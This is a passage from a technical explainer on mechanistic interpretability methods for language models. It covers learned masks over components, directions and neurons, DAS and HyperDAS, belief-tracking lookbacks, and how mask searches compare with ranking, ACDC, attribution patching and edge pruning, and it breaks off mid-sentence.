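Removal works differently, because CodeLlama-13B appears to mark the object itself as removed, without recording which box it left. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause mistakes, and tested prompts in which a hat is in Box 3 but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. The hat should still be in Box 3, but on such prompts CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49% of the time. When an object was removed and later put into another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B almost never did.

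The 2024 circuit could not have revealed this mechanism, since none of the circuit's prompts removed anything. Removal is also hard to study by patching, because the result to explain is the absence of a word, and many of the obvious alternate prompts make no sense, such as one that removes an object that was never there. Tang and colleagues tried to trace a more specific circuit for removal but did not find one.

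### Using the circuit to evaluate interpretability agents

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 study's labels, among others, to test how well a language model could work out what attention heads do. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the heads from six published circuits, along with tools for patching them and viewing their attention patterns. A second model then compared Claude's descriptions with the published ones. Four of the five researchers behind the entity-tracking study also worked on the 2026 paper.

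Claude's descriptions of several "value fetcher" heads in group A did not match the published label. Haklay and colleagues investigated and found that these heads do not consistently fit the label. The researchers do not treat the published account as ground truth, since a head may behave as described on only some prompts. This is also a reason for caution about the figure of 40 out of 40, because a mask trained on an average over many prompts can include a head that carries the object on only some of them.

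Agreement with the published labels can also mislead. Claude guessed an account of entity tracking much like the published one without running any experiments. For the indirect-object circuit, it could recite the individual heads and their roles from memory.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They measured the change for every pair of heads and used it to calculate a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published entity-tracking groups scored 0.17, random groups −0.24, and the groups Claude proposed −0.13 on average. So the four groups reflect a real difference in how the heads behave, though a score of 0.17 means the boundaries between them are not sharp.

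## Searching for directions and neurons instead of whole components

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small appear to carry both a name and a position, so replacing their whole output changes both. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by choosing prompts in which only the name or only the position differed. When both differ, a mask with one weight per head can't separate them, because it replaces either all of a head's output or none of it. Replacing only the name then requires finding the part of the activation that encodes it.

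### Two variables in one activation

Suppose a component's activation $h$ has only two entries. It stores the value of x along the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the value of y along the perpendicular direction $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$:

$$h = x\,u + y\,v$$

A later MLP block reads x as the dot product $u \cdot h$, reads y as $v \cdot h$, and adds them. The original prompt "x=6, y=2, x+y=" gives the activation (2, 6), and the alternate prompt "x=4, y=3, x+y=" gives (0, 5). A patch that transfers only x should make the model output 4 + 2 = 6, which isn't the answer to either prompt.

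| Part replaced | Patched activation | x as read | y as read | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 6) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| the whole vector | (0, 5) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| the first entry | (0, 6) | 4.8 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| the second entry | (2, 5) | 5.2 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| the part along $u$ | (0.8, 4.4) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Only the swap along $u$ changes x without changing y. Swapping the whole vector changes both variables, and so does swapping one entry, because each entry depends on both x and y. Partially patching the whole component doesn't help, since blends of (2, 6) and (0, 5) give answers between 7 and 8. A search over whole components would therefore fail here, even though the component stores x separately from y along $u$.

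The swap along $u$ removes the original's content in that direction and inserts the alternate's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = u\,(u \cdot h_a) + \big(h_o - u\,(u \cdot h_o)\big)$$

Here $h_o$ and $h_a$ are the original and alternate activations. The alternate contributes $4u$, or (2.4, 3.2). Removing $6u$ from the original leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which carries y. The two add up to (0.8, 4.4).

This works because $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular. If the model stored x and y along directions at another angle, this kind of swap along any single direction would either mix some of y into the new x or disturb y.

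### A mask over singular vectors

Nobody knows in advance which directions a real model uses. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give DCM a fixed list of candidate directions and let the mask choose among them. For one layer and one token position, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 500 prompts and store the residual stream at that position. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model they studied, each stored vector has 8,192 entries.
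2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions that together account for the stored vectors. With 500 vectors, there are at most 500 such directions, called singular vectors.
3. Give each singular vector a mask weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 now means "replace", the reverse of the convention in the original DCM.
4. Build a projection matrix $W$ from the selected directions, and patch with

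$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_a + (I - W)\,h_o$$

5. Adjust the weights with the same kind of loss as in the 2024 entity-tracking study, which rewards a high logit for the target and penalises each selected direction.

The formula in step 4 extends the swap along $u$ to several directions at once. The target in step 5 comes from a causal model of the task, as in an interchange intervention.

The researchers train each mask on 80 pairs of prompts, validate it on another 80, and round the weights to 0 or 1 for evaluation. They make a single pass through the training pairs in batches of four, so training lasts only 20 steps. The Adam optimizer changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, 0.01, at each step, so a weight can change by only about 0.2 during training. Much of the selection must therefore happen in the rounding. This doesn't undermine the accuracies, which the researchers measured after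 rounding, but a weight's value before rounding is a poor measure of how much its direction matters.

The list of candidates may also lack the right direction. In the two-entry example, suppose x and y are independent digits from the same range. The singular vectors of the raw activations then point along $u+v$ and $u-v$, so one tracks the sum of x and y and the other their difference. Swapping the sum gives x = 5.5 and y = 1.5, for an answer of 7. Swapping the difference gives x = 4.5 and y = 3.5, for an answer of 8, and no other choice from the list produces 6 either. A real residual stream has many more directions, and a mask can combine several, but the search is still limited to subspaces spanned by sets of these singular vectors.

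### Who filled which cup

Prakash and colleagues used this method to study how language models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model might be asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt includes the rule that the right answer is "unknown" if the character could not know. The dataset, CausalToM, combines 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 possible contents. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers over 90% of the questions correctly, and the researchers discarded the examples it got wrong.

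Their causal model starts with order markers, which record whether a character, an object or a drink is the first or second of its kind in the story. The model then takes two steps, each of which they call a lookback:

- In the binding lookback, the token for each drink stores the markers of the character and object that go with it. The question brings the markers for "Carla" and "cup" to the final token, and attention finds the drink whose stored markers match. The final token receives that drink's own marker, "second".
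- In the answer lookback, the final token uses the marker "second" to find the second drink, and copies the word "coffee".

If this account is right, the final token should hold "second" in some middle layers and "coffee" only later. To test this, the researchers took an alternate story in which the answer is "tea" and tea comes first. They patched the final token's activation from this story into the original. If the activation carries the word, the model should answer "tea". If it carries the marker "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer". The same pair of prompts gives a different target for each variable.

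Across 80 pairs, patches in layers 34 to 52 almost always produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 almost always produced "tea". "Beer" is a third-value target, so a copied answer can't explain it. The masks then narrowed the marker to 20 of 8,192 directions and the word to 33.

These numbers are best read as upper limits. One direction is enough in principle to distinguish "first" from "second", so 20 may remain because the singular vectors split the marker across many directions, or because the penalty was too weak to remove the unnecessary ones.

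Patching the position heads in the 2024 study produced the target in only about a third of cases, but that study used a smaller model, had seven boxes instead of two containers, and patched only a few heads. A patch to the residual stream includes what every earlier component has written at that token, so no contributing head is left out, but the result doesn't show which heads contributed.

The researchers located the earlier steps by patching whole residual-stream vectors:

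| What the activations seem to carry | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| order markers of characters and objects | characters and objects in the story | 20–34 |
| the markers for one event, with the drink's own marker | the drink | 33–38 |
| the marker of the right drink | final token | 34–52 |
| the right drink | final token | from 56 |

For the drink tokens, they used an alternate story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same drink in the reversed story, so the word stayed the same and only its place in the order changed. The model then answered with the other drink.

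Another experiment tested whether the story's markers reach both the drink and the question. If the researchers swap the markers at the character and object tokens and let the drink tokens recompute, the copies at the drink and the question both change and still match, so the swap should have no effect. If they hold the drink tokens at their original values, only the question's copy changes, and the model should pick the wrong drink. It did so for swaps in layers 20 to 34.

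In other stories, a sentence says whether one character can see what the other does. Patching that sentence from a story with the opposite visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink when the patch was in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question had the same effect after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were patched together. Prakash and colleagues infer a third lookback, in which the later tokens use a marker for the visibility sentence to retrieve information about the observed character. They could not determine exactly what that information is.

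The evidence about binding is stronger than the evidence about beliefs. Without a visibility sentence, the model only has to work out which character filled which container, which it could do without representing anyone's beliefs. The 20 and 33 directions are also specific to the CausalToM stories. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the same patches worked in similar layers, but the directions that carried the marker were quite different. The researchers found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but they patched only whole vectors in those models because they lacked the computing power to search for directions.

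### Learning the directions as well

Distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't need a list of candidates, because it learns the directions themselves. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, describe it as training a matrix $R$ of perpendicular directions while keeping the model's weights fixed. The patch is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_o + R^\top (R h_a - R h_o)$$

and the loss is low when the patched model gives the target a high probability. With the same directions, this formula and the projection in the previous method give the same result. In the two-entry example, DAS could turn its direction until it pointed along $u$, which the mask over singular vectors could not do.

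DAS also has more ways to be wrong. A patch along the direction (1, 3), scaled to length 1, gives the activation (1.5, 4.5) on the example pair. The MLP block reads x as 4.5 and y as 1.5, and the answer is 6, as required. But this direction fails on a second pair, where the alternate prompt has y=7 instead of y=3. The target is still 6, but the direction gives 7.6, while $u$ gives 6 on both pairs. DAS would also have to train 163,840 numbers to find 20 directions in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with at most 500 mask weights.

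Basic DAS requires the researcher to set the number of directions beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* introduces a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns this number along with the directions. The researcher still has to choose which layers and tokens to try, and usually repeats the search at each one.

HyperDAS automates the choice of tokens. Sun and colleagues train a second network, a transformer with eight blocks, that takes as input a description such as "the country of a city" and the activations of the model under study on two prompts. For the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris" and swaps a subspace between them, so that the model continues "Vienna is in" with "France". During training, the pairing can spread over several tokens, though a penalty discourages this. At evaluation, HyperDAS keeps only pairs in which each token is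 the other's best match.

The second network also adjusts the directions. It outputs a vector $z$ and reflects a shared matrix $R'$ with it:

$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2\,z z^\top}{z^\top z}\right)$$

A reflection keeps the directions perpendicular to one another and leaves any vector perpendicular to $z$ unchanged. In the experiments with Llama3-8B, each subspace has 128 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so by this formula the subspaces for any two concepts share at least 126 dimensions. If HyperDAS can change a city's country without changing its language, it must do so through the at most two dimensions that differ, or by choosing different tokens, or no tokens, to intervene on.

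Because $z$ depends on the two prompts as well as the description, HyperDAS can use a different subspace for each pair of prompts, whereas a mask over singular vectors selects one subspace for a variable at a given layer and token. Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS does better than earlier methods on RAVEL, and they discuss the risk that such a powerful tool adds information of its own.

| Method | What it learns | What the researcher still chooses |
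|---|---|---|
| DCM over components | which heads and MLP blocks to patch | token positions, penalty strength |
| DCM over singular vectors | which of the listed directions to patch | layer, token, penalty strength |
| DAS | the directions | layer, token, number of directions |
| Boundless DAS | the directions and their number | layer, token |
| HyperDAS | tokens and directions for each pair | layer, number of directions, description of the concept |

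For all five methods, the researcher also has to supply the prompt pairs and targets.

### Masks over individual neurons

An MLP block's output can also be divided into contributions from individual neurons. The block's hidden layer contains thousands of neurons, and each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Patching or removing a few neurons therefore changes only part of the block's output. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) uses masks over attention heads and MLP neurons to test whether a model relies on the same parameters for a fact regardless of how someone asks about it.

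The facts come from five relations, such as a country's capital or official language. The formats include open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice, picking the wrong option out of two, and judging whether a statement is true. Some questions also need a second fact, such as the capital of the country where a landmark stands. The researchers keep only facts that the model already answers correctly in every format, and they train a separate mask for each fact and each format.

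A threshold rounds each weight to 0 or 1, so the model always runs with each unit either fully selected or untouched. To compute gradients, training replaces the threshold's slope with that of a smooth function. This makes the gradient approximate, but it avoids training on fractional weights and then testing on rounded ones.

The loss has four parts. To explain them, take the fact that French is the official language of France, and the open-question format.

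**Necessity.** The researchers set the selected units to zero and push the probability of the right answer down to chance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = (p_{\text{zeroed}} - \tau)^2$$

The chance level $\tau$ is 0 for an open question, 0.25 for a question with four options and 0.5 for one with two. A model that scored well below chance on a multiple-choice question would still be using the fact to avoid the right option. For questions with options, another term raises the total probability of the wrong options, so that the model answers wrongly instead of losing the ability to answer in that format.

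**Sufficiency.** They replace "France" in the question with meaningless placeholders such as "xx", and then patch in the selected units' activations from the intact question. The right answer should become as likely as it was before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = (p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{intact}})^2$$

**Specificity.** Zeroing the selected units should not affect open questions about other countries, or questions about French in other formats. The loss penalises any change in these probabilities:

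$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{other facts}} (p_{\text{zeroed}} - p_{\text{intact}})^2 + \sum_{\text{other formats}} (p_{\text{zeroed}} - p_{\text{intact}})^2$$

A matching pair of terms applies to the patching experiment, where the selected units should not restore answers to other questions. In DCM, these are invariance desiderata.

A sparsity penalty on the share of selected units keeps the mask small. Heads and neurons have separate penalties because there are roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads.

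### Zeroing a unit and swapping its value

Any wrong answer satisfies the necessity loss, so zeroing, as a form of ablation, could satisfy it by damaging the model generally. The specificity loss excludes such damage, which would spoil other answers too. Swapping in values from a question about Japan would allow a more exact prediction, because units that carry the country should change the answer to "Japanese".

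Elhelo and colleagues swap activations in the sufficiency test, but the other prompt has no country, so there is no third value to predict. The test shows that the selected units are enough to restore the answer, but not whether they carry the country, the language or something in between.

The representative results are for official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Zeroing the units for one fact and format reduced accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89% of its original level, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The researchers measured this with phrasings they had not used in training. This is part of their answer to the concern that a search this flexible could find such units anywhere.

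For sufficiency, they report the reconstruction rate, the share of the lost accuracy that patching recovers. If accuracy fell from 90% to 10% without the country's name and patching brought it back to 70%, the rate would be 75%. The actual rates ranged from 69% to 102%. At 102%, the patched model did slightly better than the unpatched model did on the intact question.

Results for the other models and relations were similar. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest model, the drops ranged from 10% to 93%, so the units found for some formats mattered only a little. In an exception to specificity, patching the units for filling in a blank recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the masks contained neurons but no heads.

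### Whether each format has its own store of facts

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models keep separate, format-specific encodings of a fact instead of drawing on one shared store. The masks for different formats share no units only because the researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred each from using units that an earlier mask had selected. They found that the search still succeeded under this restriction, so each format has its own set of units that is necessary, largely sufficient and specific.

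Such sets can exist even if every unit helps with every format. Imagine six neurons that contribute to two formats in different amounts, and a model that needs a total of 7 to answer correctly:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open question | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| multiple choice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Zeroing neurons 1 and 2 reduces the total to 6 for the open question, which fails, and to 12 for multiple choice, which still works. Restoring only those two neurons gives totals of 8 for the open question and 2 for multiple choice, so only the open question works again. Neurons 5 and 6 do the same for multiple choice. The two pairs share no neurons and meet all the criteria, yet every neuron contributes to both formats. Separate masks therefore show that the formats rely on some units to very different degrees, which is a weaker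 claim than separate storage. The researchers acknowledge that units outside a mask may contribute in ways the mask doesn't capture.

They are evidence against one kind of shared store, in which a single record of the fact feeds a different readout for each format. Zeroing the record would harm recall of the fact in every format, and zeroing a readout would harm recall of every fact in that format. Neither happened, which rules out a clean division into record and readout, but not a graded arrangement like the six neurons.

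To see whether their restriction had caused the separation, Elhelo and colleagues retrained the masks without it. The new masks worked about as well and still had little overlap. Overlap, measured as the number of units in both masks divided by the number in either, averaged 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads. For two masks of equal size, 0.05 means about one neuron in ten is in both. Random sets of neurons from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004, so the masks share a small core of neurons beyond what chance would produce.

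This check removes only one of the two pressures against overlap. The specificity loss still penalises any unit whose removal harms the same fact in another format, so it steers the search away from shared units even when the rules allow them. Training the masks without that part of the loss would show how much the formats share without either pressure.

Formats in which the model produces the answer were, on average, easier to separate than those in which it judges or selects one. The researchers measured this with a score that combines how far the drop on the target fell short of what was intended with the unwanted changes elsewhere. A perfectly separable set scores 0, and the averages were 0.11 for producing an answer and 0.21 for judging or selecting one.

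The order in which a model learns provides separate evidence that doesn't involve masks. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could give a fact in one format should be able to give it in any other format it had mastered. Across 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, this prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format. That fits format-specific storage, though the model might instead have a fact in a shared store and not yet be able to retrieve it in every format.

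Zeroing the units for one format also leaves the fact accessible to the model. On questions about which country a landmark is in, it reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model had to answer immediately, but by only 12% to 30% when it could reason in writing first. Zeroing the units for whichever other format did the most harm reduced accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning, but by 11% to 31% with it. Written reasoning seems to let the model retrieve the fact through units it mainly uses for other formats.

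## How the search compares with single-component ranking and edge tracing

A learned mask tests a whole set of heads, directions or neurons at once. The older way to find important components is to patch them one at a time and rank them by effect. Other methods work on edges, the connections between components, and discard those that a behaviour doesn't need. The main automated ones are ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), its integrated-gradients variant (EAP-IG) and edge pruning.

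### Tracing edges automatically

Conmy and colleagues introduced automatic circuit discovery, or ACDC, in 2023. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces what the sender passes to the receiver with the value from the alternate prompt. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a threshold set by the researcher, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise, the algorithm restores it. The edges left unpatched at the end form the circuit. Each test depends on which edges are already patched, so testing the edges in a different order can produce a different circuit.

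EAP, which Syed and colleagues introduced later that year, estimates the effect of every edge without patching any of them. For an edge from a sender $s$ to a receiver $r$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (v_{a,s} - v_s) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_r}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_{a,s}$ are the sender's activations on the original and alternate prompts and $L$ is the metric. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimates for all edges. The same trick applied to whole components is attribution patching. Apart from the sign, its estimate is the slope that DCM would compute for a mask weight if every component were still unpatched.

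The estimate assumes that the metric would keep changing at its initial rate all the way to a full patch, which can be badly wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head in the indirect-object circuit, by a factor of 4.4 compared with exact patching. On a task where GPT-2 has to give a later year than the one in the prompt, the top five heads from attribution patching overlapped by 70.1% with the top five from exact patching.

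EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues in 2024, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts instead of using the slope at one end. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used the component version because exact patching was infeasible for the many heads and neurons in their models, which handle both images and text. They score a component $u$ by

$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{\,e' + \frac{i}{k}(e - e')} \right|$$

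Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' input vectors, $LD$ is the logit difference and $k$ is 5. They then took the smallest circuit that kept over 80% of the model's performance. On average, this circuit had 7% of the components for text tasks and 15% for image tasks.

Averaging the slope doesn't remove all the error. On the year task, averaging over ten points raised the overlap with exact patching only from 70.1% to 73.0%. A correction that also measures how fast the slope changes raised the overlap to 83.2%.

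Of these methods, edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the most similar to DCM. It gives each edge a random gate of the kind Louizos and colleagues devised, and trains all the gates together. The loss is low when the circuit's output matches the full model's and few edges remain. Pruned edges carry activations from the alternate prompt, so edge pruning patches nearly every edge, whereas DCM patches only a few components.

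| Method | Question | Returns | Researcher supplies | Cost per prompt pair | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | How much does this component matter? | a score per component | prompts, metric | one patched pass per component | no, if patched singly |
| Path patching | Does this component act through that one? | a score per path | prompts, metric, receivers, cut-offs | a few passes per path | only along chosen paths |
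| ACDC | Which edges can the behaviour do without? | a circuit | prompts, metric, threshold | up to one patched pass per edge | partly, depending on order |
| EAP | Roughly how much does each edge matter? | a score per edge | prompts, metric, circuit size | two forward passes, one backward | no |
| EAP-IG | The same, averaged between the prompts | a score per edge | the same, and number of points | a forward and backward pass per point | partly |
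| Edge pruning | Which few edges preserve the output? | a circuit | prompts, target size | a forward and backward pass per training step | yes |
| DCM | Which components have these causal properties? | a set of components | triples with targets, penalty strength | a forward and backward pass per training step | yes |

### Counting the passes

For each prompt pair, ranking LLaMA-13B's 1,640 candidate components takes two ordinary passes plus one patched pass per component. Each component can feed any component that runs after it, so about 1.3 million edges connect them. At an assumed ten passes per second, ranking would take under three minutes per pair, ACDC up to a day and a half, and EAP less than a second.

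Each step of training a mask needs one patched forward pass and one backward pass per triple, regardless of how many weights the mask has. Dividing every component in two doubles the computation needed for a ranking but hardly changes the computation per step, so which method needs less depends on the number of steps. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so one step takes about as much as three patched passes per triple. For gender-bias sentences, Yan and colleagues trained their masks for 15 passes through the data, equivalent to about 45 forward passes per pair. For the arithmetic task in LLaMA-13B, they used 1,000 passes through the data, equivalent to about 3,000 forward passes per pair, which is nearly twice the computation needed to rank all 1,640 components.

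A ranking might have been faster for Davies and colleagues, and one ranking would have given them sets of any size. But patching components one at a time can miss those that work together, which is the stronger reason to prefer a mask.

### How individual scores miss a pair

Suppose heads A and B are redundant copiers of x, like the earlier pair, and heads C and D have small separate effects on the answer's first digit. The logit difference in favour of the alternate answer is

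$$LD = -4 + 8ab + c + 0.5d$$

where each letter is 1 if the head is patched and 0 if not. A researcher wants the best two heads.

| Way of scoring | A | B | C | D | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch each head alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | C and D |
| attribution patching at the original prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | C and D |
| slope averaged between the two prompts | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | A and B |
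| restore each head alone in the alternate run | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | A and B |

Patching C and D gives −2.5, so the model keeps its original answer, while patching A and B gives +4. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, also fails here. It picks C first, then D, because adding either A or B to C has no effect.

The averaged slope finds the pair because A and B change together on the way from one prompt to the other, so each has an effect while the other is partly patched. A mask that starts with every head half-patched works for the same reason. With λ at 2, it would keep A and B and drop the other two heads.

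In the last row of the table, individual scores are also enough to find the pair, because noising and denoising are asymmetric. A researcher who doesn't know how the model combines the heads would have to rank them using both noising and denoising.

Edge-tracing methods can also handle A and B, but they may keep only one of them. If ACDC patches A's connections first, the answer doesn't change, so it leaves them patched. Patching B's connections would then change the answer, so it keeps B. In the opposite order, it would keep A. Edge pruning also needs only one, because one is enough to preserve the answer and a second adds to the penalty. DCM must select both when a triple's target is the alternate answer, because the answer won't change until the mask has replaced both.

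### A learned mask against ranking and greedy search

Real components interact too, as Yan and colleagues found when they patched pairs of heads, and separately pairs of MLP layers, in GPT-2 small. They then tested whether a learned mask could exploit these interactions. Their method, penalized gradient-based causal tracing (PGB-CT), minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

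where $m_i$ is the patched share of component $i$ and $\ell$ is the effect to maximise. The fraction keeps the loss between 0 and 1 even if the effect is huge. The first penalty charges for the total amount of patching. The second is zero for a component that is fully patched or not patched at all and largest for one that is half-patched, so it pushes weights away from the middle. Both penalties grow stronger during training, which stops once no more than the desired number of weights exceed 0.5. When the researchers removed the first penalty in GPT-2 small, the search no longer found a sparse set, and when they removed the second, its scores fell.

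Their main test measures gender bias. A sentence from the WinoGender dataset begins "The technician told the customer that she", and the researchers compare two continuations. "Could pay with cash" makes the customer the woman, which fits the stereotype, and "had completed the repair" makes the technician the woman. They patch in activations from the same sentence with "he" and compute

$$\ell = \frac{\tilde P(\text{repair})/\tilde P(\text{cash})}{P(\text{repair})/P(\text{cash})} - 1$$

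where $P$ is the average probability of a continuation's tokens before patching and $\tilde P$ is the same after patching. A score of 0.2 means that the patch raised the ratio by 20%. These are the results for the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium:

| Method | 10% of heads | 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| individual ranking | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
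| PGB-CT | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |
| greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |

PGB-CT scores about 6% higher than ranking at 10% and 14% higher at 40%, mainly because ranking hardly improves as it adds more heads. Ranking still scores well above the random sets, so in this case the individual scores contain most of the useful information.

The time given for greedy search is longer than it needed for the result in the first column, because Yan and colleagues timed it until it had selected 40% of the heads. Selecting 40% requires testing about 47,000 sets, while selecting 10% requires about 14,000. At the same speed, greedy search would have reached its first-column result of 0.208 in about 105 minutes. That is still 67 times as long as PGB-CT needed, for a gain of 0.005.

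Which method is faster depends on the size of the model. In DistilGPT2, with 72 heads, ranking took 0.18 minutes and PGB-CT took 0.43. In GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads, ranking took 29.38 minutes and PGB-CT took 3.45.

WinoGender has only 44 sentences, and each method appears to have been scored on the same sentences used to choose its heads. A flexible search can fit the quirks of 44 sentences more closely than a ranking can, so some of its advantage might disappear on new ones. The search also did not always beat ranking, although Yan and colleagues report that it did for every model and sparsity level. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top 10% of heads by individual score reached 0.450 on WinoGender, against 0.366 for PGB-CT. On WinoBias, a similar dataset, PGB-CT scored higher in the same model, with 0.752 against 0.279 for ranking.

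PGB-CT has a much larger lead on MLP neurons. The researchers compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after sentences such as "The nurse said that", patched from "The man said that". With up to 10% of GPT-2 small's neurons, ranking scored 127 and PGB-CT scored 1,320. In GPT-2 medium, ranking scored 125 and PGB-CT scored 68 million.

These figures confirm that the neurons' effects aren't additive, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about where the model stores gender. In the nurse example from Vig and colleagues, changing the whole prompt to "man" multiplied the ratio of "he" to "she" by about 95. A patch that multiplies it by millions must be putting the model into a state that neither prompt produces. The search could select such a patch because its objective only rewards a larger effect. A desideratum instead specifies the output that the patch should produce, and usually adds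 cases in which the output should not change.

### Whether DCM fails

Yan and colleagues also tried DCM on WinoGender. They write that it consistently failed in practice, though in their appendices they report that it found some sets that scored close to PGB-CT's. It settled only at certain set sizes, so they couldn't get the size they wanted. It also failed to reduce the set to a single component when they tried to match the results of ordinary one-at-a-time patching.

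Yan and colleagues blame the penalty. At the end of training, both methods had selected a similar share of the heads, but many of DCM's weights were still far from 0 and 1. From these weights, they infer that rounding such a mask could lower the score considerably, but they did not measure the effect of rounding.

Davies and colleagues, by contrast, found that rounding typically did little harm. Both findings could be right, since the settings were very different. Davies and colleagues used logit differences on arithmetic problems with λ = 0.03, while Yan and colleagues used a probability ratio on gendered sentences with λ = 0.00001.

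The square-root penalty discourages half-patching only in proportion to its strength, λ. The penalty for two half-patched components is larger than the penalty for one fully patched component by 0.012 at λ = 0.03, but by only 0.000004 at λ = 0.00001. Under PGB-CT's penalty, at the strengths Yan and colleagues used for this comparison, the difference is 0.0005, about 120 times the square-root penalty's difference at λ = 0.00001. We therefore expect DCM to leave more weights near the middle at the strength they chose.

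Yan and colleagues could not have used a penalty of 0.03 per head, because effects on this task are small. Even the greedy search reached only 0.05 in GPT-2 small, so that penalty would have removed almost every head. A value between 0.03 and the one they used might have worked better, or no value might give a mask that is both a useful size and nearly binary. They were also testing DCM as a rival to their own method, on a task with no invariance condition. Their results are a good reason to check the weights before rounding, but they don't establish that DCM fails on the kind of task for which Davies and colleagues designed it.

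### Two component lists for the same task

PGB-CT partially checks the 2023 result on the variable-binding task in LLaMA-13B. Yan and colleagues first searched jointly over heads and individual neurons, but the search selected almost only neurons, which far outnumber heads (GPT-2 medium, for example, has 24,576 neurons and 384 heads). They therefore treated each MLP block as a single component, as Davies and colleagues had done, and searched for ten components.

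| | Heads on both lists | Heads on one list | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | 11.11, 12.7, 15.11, 15.25, 18.18 | 12.0, 17.17, 18.11, 19.20 | 27 |
| Yan and colleagues | the same five | 16.1, 19.25, 21.13 | 5, 6 |

The five matches are very unlikely to be luck. Two random sets of ten from 1,640 components would share 0.06 components on average. If both searches had drawn their heads at random from layers 11 to 21, where all of these heads are, they would still share only about 0.16 on average.

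The five matches could be an artefact only if the papers numbered their components differently. Both count heads from 0, since the 2023 list includes head 12.0 and Yan and colleagues' list for the smaller LLaMA-7B includes head 13.0. Neither paper states whether it counts layers from 0 or 1, but if they differed, the five matching pairs of numbers would be a coincidence.

The differences are harder to interpret because the searches may have had different objectives. Davies and colleagues trained on logit differences for both desiderata and patched only the final token. Yan and colleagues took their task from the same dataset but name next-token accuracy as the metric, which has no useful gradient for training. They don't specify the smoother loss they must have trained on, how it combined the two desiderata, or which tokens they patched.

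Which tokens the patches cover matters for MLP blocks 5 and 6. These blocks come before all the heads on either list, so they can't process a value that those heads have copied to the final token. But if the patches covered the whole prompt, an early MLP block could carry the value of x at the token where x receives it. The disagreement about MLP blocks therefore doesn't show that either search's result is wrong, and the overlap is fair evidence that the five heads matter to this task.

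In LLaMA-7B, the search for 15 components returned MLP block 10 and 14 heads in layers 8 through 25. Most of the components were again heads in the middle of the network, but there is no 2023 list for that model to compare them with.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These comparisons each use different tasks and scores. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, gives researchers a common set of both, in two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method ranks components or edges by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the alternate prompt and computes the faithfulness

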